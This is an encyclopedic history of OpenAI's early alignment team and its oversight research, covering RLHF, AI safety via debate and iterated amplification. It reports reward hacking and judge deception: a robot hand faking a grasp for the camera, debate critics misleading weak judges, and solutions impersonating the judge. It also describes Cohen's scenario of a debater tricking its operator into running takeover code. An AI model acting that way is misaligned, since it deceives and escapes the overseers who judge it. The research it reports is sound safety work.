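# OpenAI's early alignment team and its oversight research, 2017–2021

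## The team and the problem of judging work beyond human skill

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. From 2017 to 2021, a small group of its researchers worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Their main subject was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The group proposed several such methods and tested them on language models and human experts. It also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies later adopted as a standard step in training chatbots.

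### Training on human approval

The systems in this history are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers bit by bit so that the outputs improve. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to write. In reinforcement learning, a network, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely.

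A video game's score can serve as the reward for training a system, but most useful work has no score, so someone has to supply a reward. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer in the group, told Wiblin and Harris in *PhD or programming?* (2018) that any hand-written reward for an interesting task will have loopholes, and that powerful systems will exploit them. The alternative is to ask people which behaviour they prefer. But a system trained on human approval learns what looks good to its judges, which matches what is good only as far as the judges can tell the difference.

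OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The problem was easy to fix because anyone can recognise a real grasp from a better angle, and the researchers knew what information the judges lacked.

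The robot hand came out of the group's first major project, a collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten reward with a reward model: a second neural network that learns to predict which of several outputs a person would prefer, and whose score then serves as the training signal. Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and adjusted itself to raise the predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model adjusted itself to fit all the choices so far. To get from scores to choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise preferences. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's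 total scores for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73 per cent. Training reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between these predictions and people's actual choices. Because judges make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which caps the prediction at 95 per cent.

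Christiano and colleagues applied an existing method, reinforcement learning from human preferences, on a larger scale. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's activity, at three to five seconds a comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the game's own score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert the agent never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real human judges comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated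 robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. According to OpenAI, staff then spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

In a side experiment, Christiano and colleagues had the reward model learn only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. Agents sometimes drifted into behaviour that it scored highly but the true reward did not. In Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent trains. Their procedure is the basic form of RLHF, which trains a model by reinforcement learning to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements.

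### When the system knows more than the judge

People can easily judge a backflip, even though it is hard to specify. Amodei acknowledged in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that training AI on such judgments had so far worked only in very simple environments. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote that asking people to judge behaviour can fail when the task is too complicated for them to judge directly. This problem occupied the group from then on.

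Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrated this in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* with a physicist who is hired to answer questions and paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Careful work earns the physicist nothing extra, so the arrangement encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Rewarding an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics based on human evaluation would go wrong in the same way, even if the method works well for weaker systems. White lines on the screen would not help here, because the layperson would not know what to look for.

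How much help a judge needs depends on the task, as Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate paper, explained in Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Irving is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip. Other answers look right but contain a hidden flaw, which the judge would recognise if somebody pointed it out. On harder questions, the judge cannot tell whether the criticism is sound without hearing a reply to it. Irving added that people judge badly on ordinary tasks too. In one social science experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés identical except for the name, and applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A reward model trained on those employers' decisions would learn their bias.

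In *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for an April 2019 talk, Irving (2019) described the group's aim as systems that reliably do what humans want, "even if we understood all the consequences". No actual judge understands all the consequences. Irving sketched the danger as two curves, the reward that a person predicts and the actual reward, which may diverge once a system passes human level. The sketch was a conjecture, not based on measurements. The group proposed having AI systems help people supervise AI systems, either by arguing against each other before a human judge (debate) or by answering the easier subquestions of a hard question (iterated amplification).

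### The bet on existing machine learning

The group began testing its ideas before stronger systems existed, for reasons Christiano had given in November 2016. He thought that machine learning of the existing kind might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. People would need much more computation to build it, but no new insight into how intelligence works. He gave this "prosaic" AGI a probability of more than 10 per cent. If AGI did arrive this way, he argued, researchers already knew roughly what they would have to align and could start.

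Christiano argued that missing details about future AI systems were a poor reason to delay alignment research, because the benefit of knowing them is bounded. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on some unknown detail of the future system, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. Researchers can bet on that possibility, so knowing the detail in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one quarter, the gain is at most fourfold.

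Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, rejected the plan for a different reason. They thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that such a claim has to rule out every possible solution, and that nobody had argued it with nearly enough rigour. He added that if the pessimists were right, it would still be worth finding out early, because safety would then depend on developers agreeing to hold back.

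Amodei held a similar view for more practical reasons. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview with Wiblin (2017), he said that a wrong objective can cause the same kind of failure in an AGI as in a cleaning robot or a simple game-playing agent. Researchers could therefore study such failures in weak systems, where experiments produce results quickly.

Experiments with existing models were less useful for studying oversight than for studying badly chosen rewards. On open-ended questions, the models of 2017 knew far less than the people judging them, so experiments with them could not yet reproduce the difficulty of judging work beyond human skill. The team instead had human experts play the part of the AI systems while less expert people judged them. This tests whether a set of rules favours honest experts, but not whether a neural network trained under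 the same rules would behave as the experts do.

### Members, names and neighbouring teams

Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and had worked at Baidu and Google Brain, joined OpenAI in July 2016. The *Timeline of OpenAI* lists him as team lead for AI safety. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Paul Christiano, a co-author, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley who had won prizes for his work in theoretical computer science. Christiano interned at OpenAI for part of 2016 and returned full-time in January 2017. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he and Christiano were the whole safety team, in an organisation of about 55 people, and that a third member would start within weeks.

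Geoffrey Irving came from Google Brain, where he had co-led work on neural networks that prove theorems, and was in the group by the time the debate paper appeared in May 2018. Ziegler left a doctorate at Stanford and joined around mid-2018 to build and test prototypes of the researchers' ideas. By February 2019, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on OpenAI's policy team, was working with Irving on the case for bringing social scientists into safety research. Beth Barnes had been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist (Filan, 2021). Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he had hired her at OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang were the main researchers on the debate experiments with people. Jeff Wu, who had helped build the language model GPT-2, commented on a draft of the write-up of those experiments and became central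 to the work on summaries.

The group changed its name as OpenAI grew. In 2017 it was simply the safety team. By April 2019, according to Irving's slides, the safety side of OpenAI had four parts:

| Subteam | Its question |
|---|---|
| Reflection | What do people want, and what answers would they endorse after reflection? |
| Clarity | What is going on inside a neural network? |
| Robustness | What can still go wrong when the training objective is right? |
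| Foresight | How do neural networks change as they grow? |

The Reflection team did most of the oversight research. The people who ran the debate experiments called themselves "Reflection-Humans". Chris Olah led Clarity, the interpretability team. The policy team was separate from the safety teams and worked on cooperation between laboratories and governments, and on OpenAI's own commitments.

Irving and Christiano led the oversight work. LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, says Irving led the Reflection team before he moved to DeepMind. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano joined in September 2026, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Amodei became vice president of research during this period and left at the end of 2020.

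Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that the Reflection team still had only seven members at the end of 2020 and was later renamed Alignment. He identified the members by the author list of the 2020 paper on summaries. Without Amodei and the language-model researcher Alec Radford, the list is Christiano, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss. Barnes is not on it, though she was still at OpenAI in April 2021, so the count does not include everyone who worked on oversight.

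The main results of the group and its close collaborators appeared in this order:

- **June 2017:** the preference-learning paper with DeepMind
- **May 2018:** the proposal for debate
- **October 2018:** the first experiments with iterated amplification
- **February 2019:** Irving and Askell's argument for recruiting social scientists
- **September 2019:** GPT-2 models that learned from human comparisons of their text
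- **September 2020:** language models that learned to summarize from human judgements
- **December 2020:** an account of obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false answer with a flaw that neither debater can locate
- **September 2021:** summaries of whole books
- **December 2021:** WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser

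## Debate between two AI systems

In May 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a zero-sum game between two AI systems. The systems argue for different answers, and a less capable human judge picks the winner.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the idea grew out of iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal. Irving had pictured a network that answers questions, another that explains the answers, another that explains the explanations, and so on without a clear end. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gave him the idea for a simpler arrangement in which each network looks for flaws in the previous one's output. The networks would then be playing a zero-sum game, and AlphaGo had shown how strong machine learning can become at such games.

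### The rules and a short example

A debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

The debaters learn by self-play. One network argues both sides of many debates, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior that wins. People could not judge that many debates, so a reward model trained on human verdicts would judge most of them. Each debate opens with the system's answer, and the system learns to give answers that win. After training, a user can take the answer without watching a debate.

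Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

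A complete comparison of the two places would also cover the beaches, the season and much else. Every point has possible replies, which have replies of their own, so the whole argument forms an enormous tree. The debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters play well, one path is enough, because each steers towards the opponent's weakest point. If Bob could have won by talking about beaches, he would have done so. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and get a fair idea of who is better without understanding the moves.

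This works only under stricter rules than people usually follow in arguments. A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's claims, even if the opponent made several others, and loses by changing answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

The same method could handle answers too long for a judge to read. Irving gave the example of two debaters who each write a 300-page book and then argue about which is better. If one book hides a malicious argument in the middle, the other debater only has to point to that passage.

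The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If the claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and they may well give the same answer. Irving and colleagues said the claim would have to be tested in each setting. They also hoped ordinary training methods would find the honest strategy, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

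### What a limited judge can settle

To show how much a debate might add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues borrowed from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by the resources needed to solve or verify them. In place of a person, they imagined a judge that is a computer program working in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program is fast but limited. What it can settle depends on the help it gets:

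| Help for the judge | What the judge does | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works out the answer | P | Imitating correct answers |
| One agent proposes an answer | Checks the answer | NP | Reinforcement learning from human judgements |
| Two debaters argue over many rounds | Checks where the argument ends | PSPACE | Self-play in debate |

A large sudoku is a typical NP problem, since it may be hard to solve but a finished grid is easy to check. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A grandmaster's move comes with no short proof that it is the best one, because whether it is best depends on every possible reply.

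The proof turns a question into a formula and the debate into a game played on the formula. Take three variables that can each be 0 or 1:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and (z ≠ y)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The formula means that there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes both conditions true. Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses values for the ∃ variables and Bob for the ∀ variable, in the order they appear. Alice should open with x = 1, which satisfies the first condition whatever Bob does. Bob then picks y, Alice picks the opposite value for z, and the judge checks that the three values satisfy the formula. If Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob could have won by choosing y = 0.

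Now suppose that Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y. The formula becomes ∃x ∃z ∀y, with the same two conditions, and it is false because Bob can win by copying Alice's z. In general, with optimal play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the judge checks only one of them. By a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of variables, so debate with optimal play can settle any such problem.

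Counting prime numbers shows the same thing without formulas. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about seven splits, she is making a false claim about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to test that number and check that the counts add up at each split. Doubling the range adds one more round, so a debate of a few hundred rounds could settle a count that no computer could finish. Debaters can use the same halving to dispute the result of a very long computation, until they disagree about a single step.

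The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem. None of this is true of neural networks and people, and Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy. The theorem answers one possible objection, that a weak judge must always limit what the debaters can be trained to do. It gives no reason to expect that real debaters can find the winning moves, and the team later encountered arguments where the debaters apparently could not find them.

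### Debating with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues first tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels and then froze it. It identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time with 6 random pixels and 48.2 per cent with 4.

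The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The debater whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. In one game that Irving and colleagues described in OpenAI's announcement, the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater answered with pixels from the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

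| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did much better when the liar had to commit to one digit than when the liar could adapt the story to the pixels already on the board. This was true even though the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Moving second also helped the honest player. With 6 pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4 per cent of games when the liar moved first and 87.4 per cent when the honest player did. The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, perhaps because the players could reveal only non-black pixels and so could not use a black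 pixel to rule out an 8.

This experiment is weak evidence about debates in language. Its debaters showed the judge pixels, which cannot be false the way sentences can. The judge lacked only information, whereas a person overseeing a very capable system would also be unable to follow its reasoning. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They were not trained, so the experiment tested how the game turns out under strong play but not whether training would produce such play.

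OpenAI also put a version of the game for people on a public website. An honest player and a liar see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is in front of a judge who cannot see it. They can say anything and draw rectangles, but each may reveal only one pixel. For example, the honest player might say that a spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the liar has to invent something else. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Staff played the game informally, and the honest side usually won. They usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions so that the liar had time to make up details. OpenAI reported no formal results, and cats and dogs are an easy case because everyone involved knows what both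 animals look like.

### Objections and early replies

Irving and colleagues discussed at length how debate might fail. Several of the possible failures involve the judge. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so if one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggested training judges, using several and giving more weight to the better ones, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. They thought debate must work above some level of judging skill, but did not know whether people reach it.

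Judges may also fail to understand the debate. If two systems disagree about a mathematical proof of several thousand pages, they can narrow the dispute to one inference. A person unfamiliar with the objects involved can still check whether that conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this answer uncomfortable, and it does not cover arguments that depend on concepts nobody has managed to formalise. A debate that follows a single line of argument is also poorly suited to conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For these cases, they proposed requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. When a short debate cannot establish an answer, they wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission.

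Another worry is that the method may be circular. If a reward model gives most of the verdicts, it has to judge well before the debaters can learn. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if judging required human-level ability, developers would have to align the judge first, which is the original problem. Irving hoped that checking one statement against the next would be much easier than producing a long chain of reasoning, but called the matter unresolved.

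Training might also go wrong even with a good judge. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One could then start lying again and win. Training debaters against earlier versions of themselves sometimes prevents such cycles in other games, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

Rewarding a system for being convincing also sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues replied that it would be worse to have the judge reward both debaters for seeming honest, because they could agree on a consistent lie and both collect the reward. Debate protects against this because an opponent can win by exposing the lie. The researchers added that the intended game doesn't require either debater to argue for a falsehood, since both choose their own answers.

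Gordon Worley (2018), in *Thoughts on "AI safety via debate"*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded that judges could punish lies reliably enough to stop debaters from telling them. Worley also objected to the rule against changing answers. If Alice has answered Alaska, and Bob's mention of Bali makes her realise that Hawaii is best, the rules forbid her to switch. This is a fair criticism of a single debate, but training consists of many. Irving compared it to Go, where each game has a loser but players collectively learn which moves are best. A debater that loses with Alaska has a reason to open with Hawaii next time. This reply assumes that the system has practised on enough similar questions before anyone relies on its answer.

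Michael Cohen's *The "AI Debate" Debate* (2020) raised the possibility that a sufficiently capable debater might trick the operator into running code that takes over the world and then settles the debate in that debater's favour. Having two debaters would offer little protection if both were pushing the operator towards something dangerous. Irving and colleagues had already considered that a debater might manipulate the judge. They proposed keeping statements short, reasoning that a single sentence would probably not be enough to manipulate the judge, and expected the opponent to point out the attempt. However, short statements mean that a complicated answer needs more rounds to defend. Cohen instead proposed sealing the human moderator in a box and ending the debate when the moderator leaves, so that nothing the moderator does afterwards can affect the result.

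Christiano answered that an oversight method is unlikely to be safe unless its honest answers can compete with what a malicious system could produce, because people need those answers to keep such systems in check. He added that if an AI system could easily kill its operators to win a debate, somebody else's system would probably have killed them already. Cohen expected the leading projects to be months ahead of everyone else, which would leave time to use a system that is safe under controlled conditions but less capable than an unsafe one. They disagreed mostly about how AI development would unfold, and experiments with debaters could not settle that.

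### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Language models became good enough for such experiments about five years after the proposal. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about long passages that the judge, another language model, could not read. The judge saw only the arguments and any quotations that a program had verified. During training, the judge also learned from the correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for a judge that saw no arguments. But more skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the judge.

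In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while the debaters improved. On similar questions about short stories, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. When they trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, they found no such link between its skill and the judge's accuracy. This supports the idea that an opponent makes persuasion safer. But in both studies the experimenters told one debater to defend a wrong answer, so neither could show whether debate teaches a system to give better answers of its own, which was the point of the original proposal.

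In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026), Wells and colleagues trained language models through debate. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They tried debates of two and four turns. For comparison, they also trained one proposer directly on the correct answers, as a ceiling, and another on the judge's verdict with no critic, as a floor. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and both forms of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling.

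In the four-turn debates, the judge got much worse. After the first 50 training steps it rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Often the critic first agreed that a solution looked right, then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. Irving and colleagues had hoped that false criticisms would be harder to make than to refute, but here they had become easier.

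The training method may explain why the solutions improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. It compared eight attempts at each problem, so a correct attempt could still come out ahead if the judge rejected it a little less often than the wrong ones. Wells and colleagues advised against reading too much into the gain. Their plots show one run per method, and they had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. When they used a stronger judge, which could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, debate had no clear advantage, and the critic still learned to mislead the judge, though more slowly.

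They blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and always gave the critic the last word. The 2018 game does not force anyone to attack a correct answer, but Wells and colleagues departed from it for a practical reason. When both debaters were free to propose solutions, they often proposed essentially the same one, then agreed or argued over trivial details. Irving and colleagues wanted training to end with both debaters giving the same true answer, but identical answers at the start of training leave the judge with little to decide.

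A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a better result with a similar game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge replaces human judges. They used harder problems, which the model could not yet solve reliably, and gave each solution a reward equal to the share of eight judge votes in its favour. The critic received the remainder. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

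The 2-point difference is small, and the stability matters more, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But the stability depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and it learned only slowly.

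Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping those that did best with the judge. Improving the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as improving both, though longer debates made the judge harder to fool. In preliminary trials, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic brought no benefit. Their trials are the more direct test, because selecting among outputs cannot uncover tricks that a model almost never produces before training, and the critics' worst behaviour emerged during training.

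In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained debaters on programming and logic problems. They found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further replies made no difference. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the proposer reply helped, but only after they deliberately weakened the judge.

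Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a definite right answer, and even on those tasks the results vary with the rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a later variant of debate and found misaligned incentives, although they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The judges in all these training experiments were also AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people can use a debate to correct their mistakes and weaker models cannot. If so, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a person.

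## Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the older of the group's two proposals, a person builds the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones, which a model supplies. The model learns to give the person's final answer directly. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method and ran the first experiments with it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

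Iterated amplification was meant for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade, such as designing a city's transit system. No one person can take in enough of the plan to judge it, and data on how the finished system performs would arrive ten years too late.

With amplification, a person comparing two transit designs could ask copies of the model which one is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. These questions can be split further, for instance by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the answers, the person must decide how much a more reliable service is worth and which risks are acceptable. The model learns these value judgements from the person's final answers while it learns about transit, so nobody has to write them down as a reward.

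### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X, and let Amplify(H, X) stand for the person working with several copies of the model. Each new version of the model learns to imitate the person working with the previous version:

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Xₙ)

A person could not answer enough questions to train X this way. A second network, H′, therefore learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions. Four processes run side by side:

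1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁, which X answers with A₁. After a fixed number of subquestions, *k*, H gives a final answer A. The program stores the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict the subquestions and final answers that H chose.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program records each question and its final answer.
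4. X learns from these pairs to answer the question directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the only useful examples come from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X's answers to help answer slightly harder questions. H′ has to keep learning because H responds differently as X's answers change.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero searches for a better move than its network would choose without searching, and the network then learns to choose that move. Amplification has no equivalent of a game's rules for winning, so a good answer is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines the results.

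Each round of training splits a problem into subquestions only once, and the finished model answers directly. It may solve the problem quite differently from the person who taught it. Christiano and colleagues considered this important because working on separate pieces is often much less efficient than looking at a problem as a whole. The drawback is that the model's answer comes without subquestions that somebody could check.

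### A permutation worked by hand

One of their tasks uses a permutation, a rule that rearranges a set of elements. Take a small one on the numbers 1 to 5:

1 → 4, 4 → 2, 2 → 5, 5 → 3, 3 → 1

The question is where 1 ends up after eight applications of the rule. If σ is the permutation, the splitting rule for an even number of applications is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

For an odd number, one more application follows at the end. Here the person asks where 1 ends up after four applications, and then where that result ends up after four more:

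- **The first four:** Two applications take 1 to 2 (by way of 4), and two more take 2 to 3 (by way of 5). The answer is 3.
- **The next four:** Two applications take 3 to 4 (by way of 1), and two more take 4 to 5 (by way of 2). The answer is 5.

So 1 ends up at 5. Training builds up to long questions in stages. X first learns to answer questions about two or three applications, which the person can work out without X by looking up one application at a time. For four applications, the person asks X about two applications twice. Once X is reliable at four, the person can answer a question about eight by asking X about four twice. The fifth stage covers the hardest questions in the experiment, with up to 63 applications.

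Errors can accumulate from one level to the next. If X is right about four applications 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, two calls to X are both right only about 90 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

### Five tasks and a scripted expert

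No person took part in the experiments. A hand-written script played H, and it split questions on five tasks:

| Task | Question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after many applications? | Do half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Look up the definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
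| Union find | What is the label of the group of linked points that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

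The script never saw the whole permutation or network, but it could look up single facts, such as whether two points are neighbours, and always got the right answer. Similarly, a person overseeing work on a hundred-page design document would be able to read only a passage here and there. When the answers from X were inconsistent or inconclusive, the script returned a question mark instead of guessing.

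Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained networks on the correct answers, also starting with small problems. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than these networks. It used about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer required calling X and H′ between three and ten times.

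The networks trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the script, roughly a thousand times fewer. That difference matters if the expert is a person. But these questions can be split using very simple rules. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, since imitating a person might require a good language model. They still expected learning to split questions to be easier than learning to answer them.

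The experiments showed that a model can learn steadily from improving copies of itself without being given the correct answers to whole questions. Because the script split questions by a method known to work, they could not show whether people can split up interesting questions, or whether a network can learn the messy way people would do it. The subquestions also had much the same form as the originals. For a question about a transit system, the model's designers would have to make sure that training covered every kind of subquestion that might come up.

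Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would need reinforcement learning, with the amplified system providing the reward, but they did not test this version. It would bring back the risk that a model learns to look good to its judge, although the judge would now have the model's help.

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

If the loop worked perfectly and went on forever, the model would answer as a person would who could consult that same model. Christiano had described this ideal in 2016. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he reposted on LessWrong in 2018, a man named Hugh has a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for the essay's title. In the notation above,

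HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

If everyone in the tree asks three subquestions, there are 59,049 people ten levels down. Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

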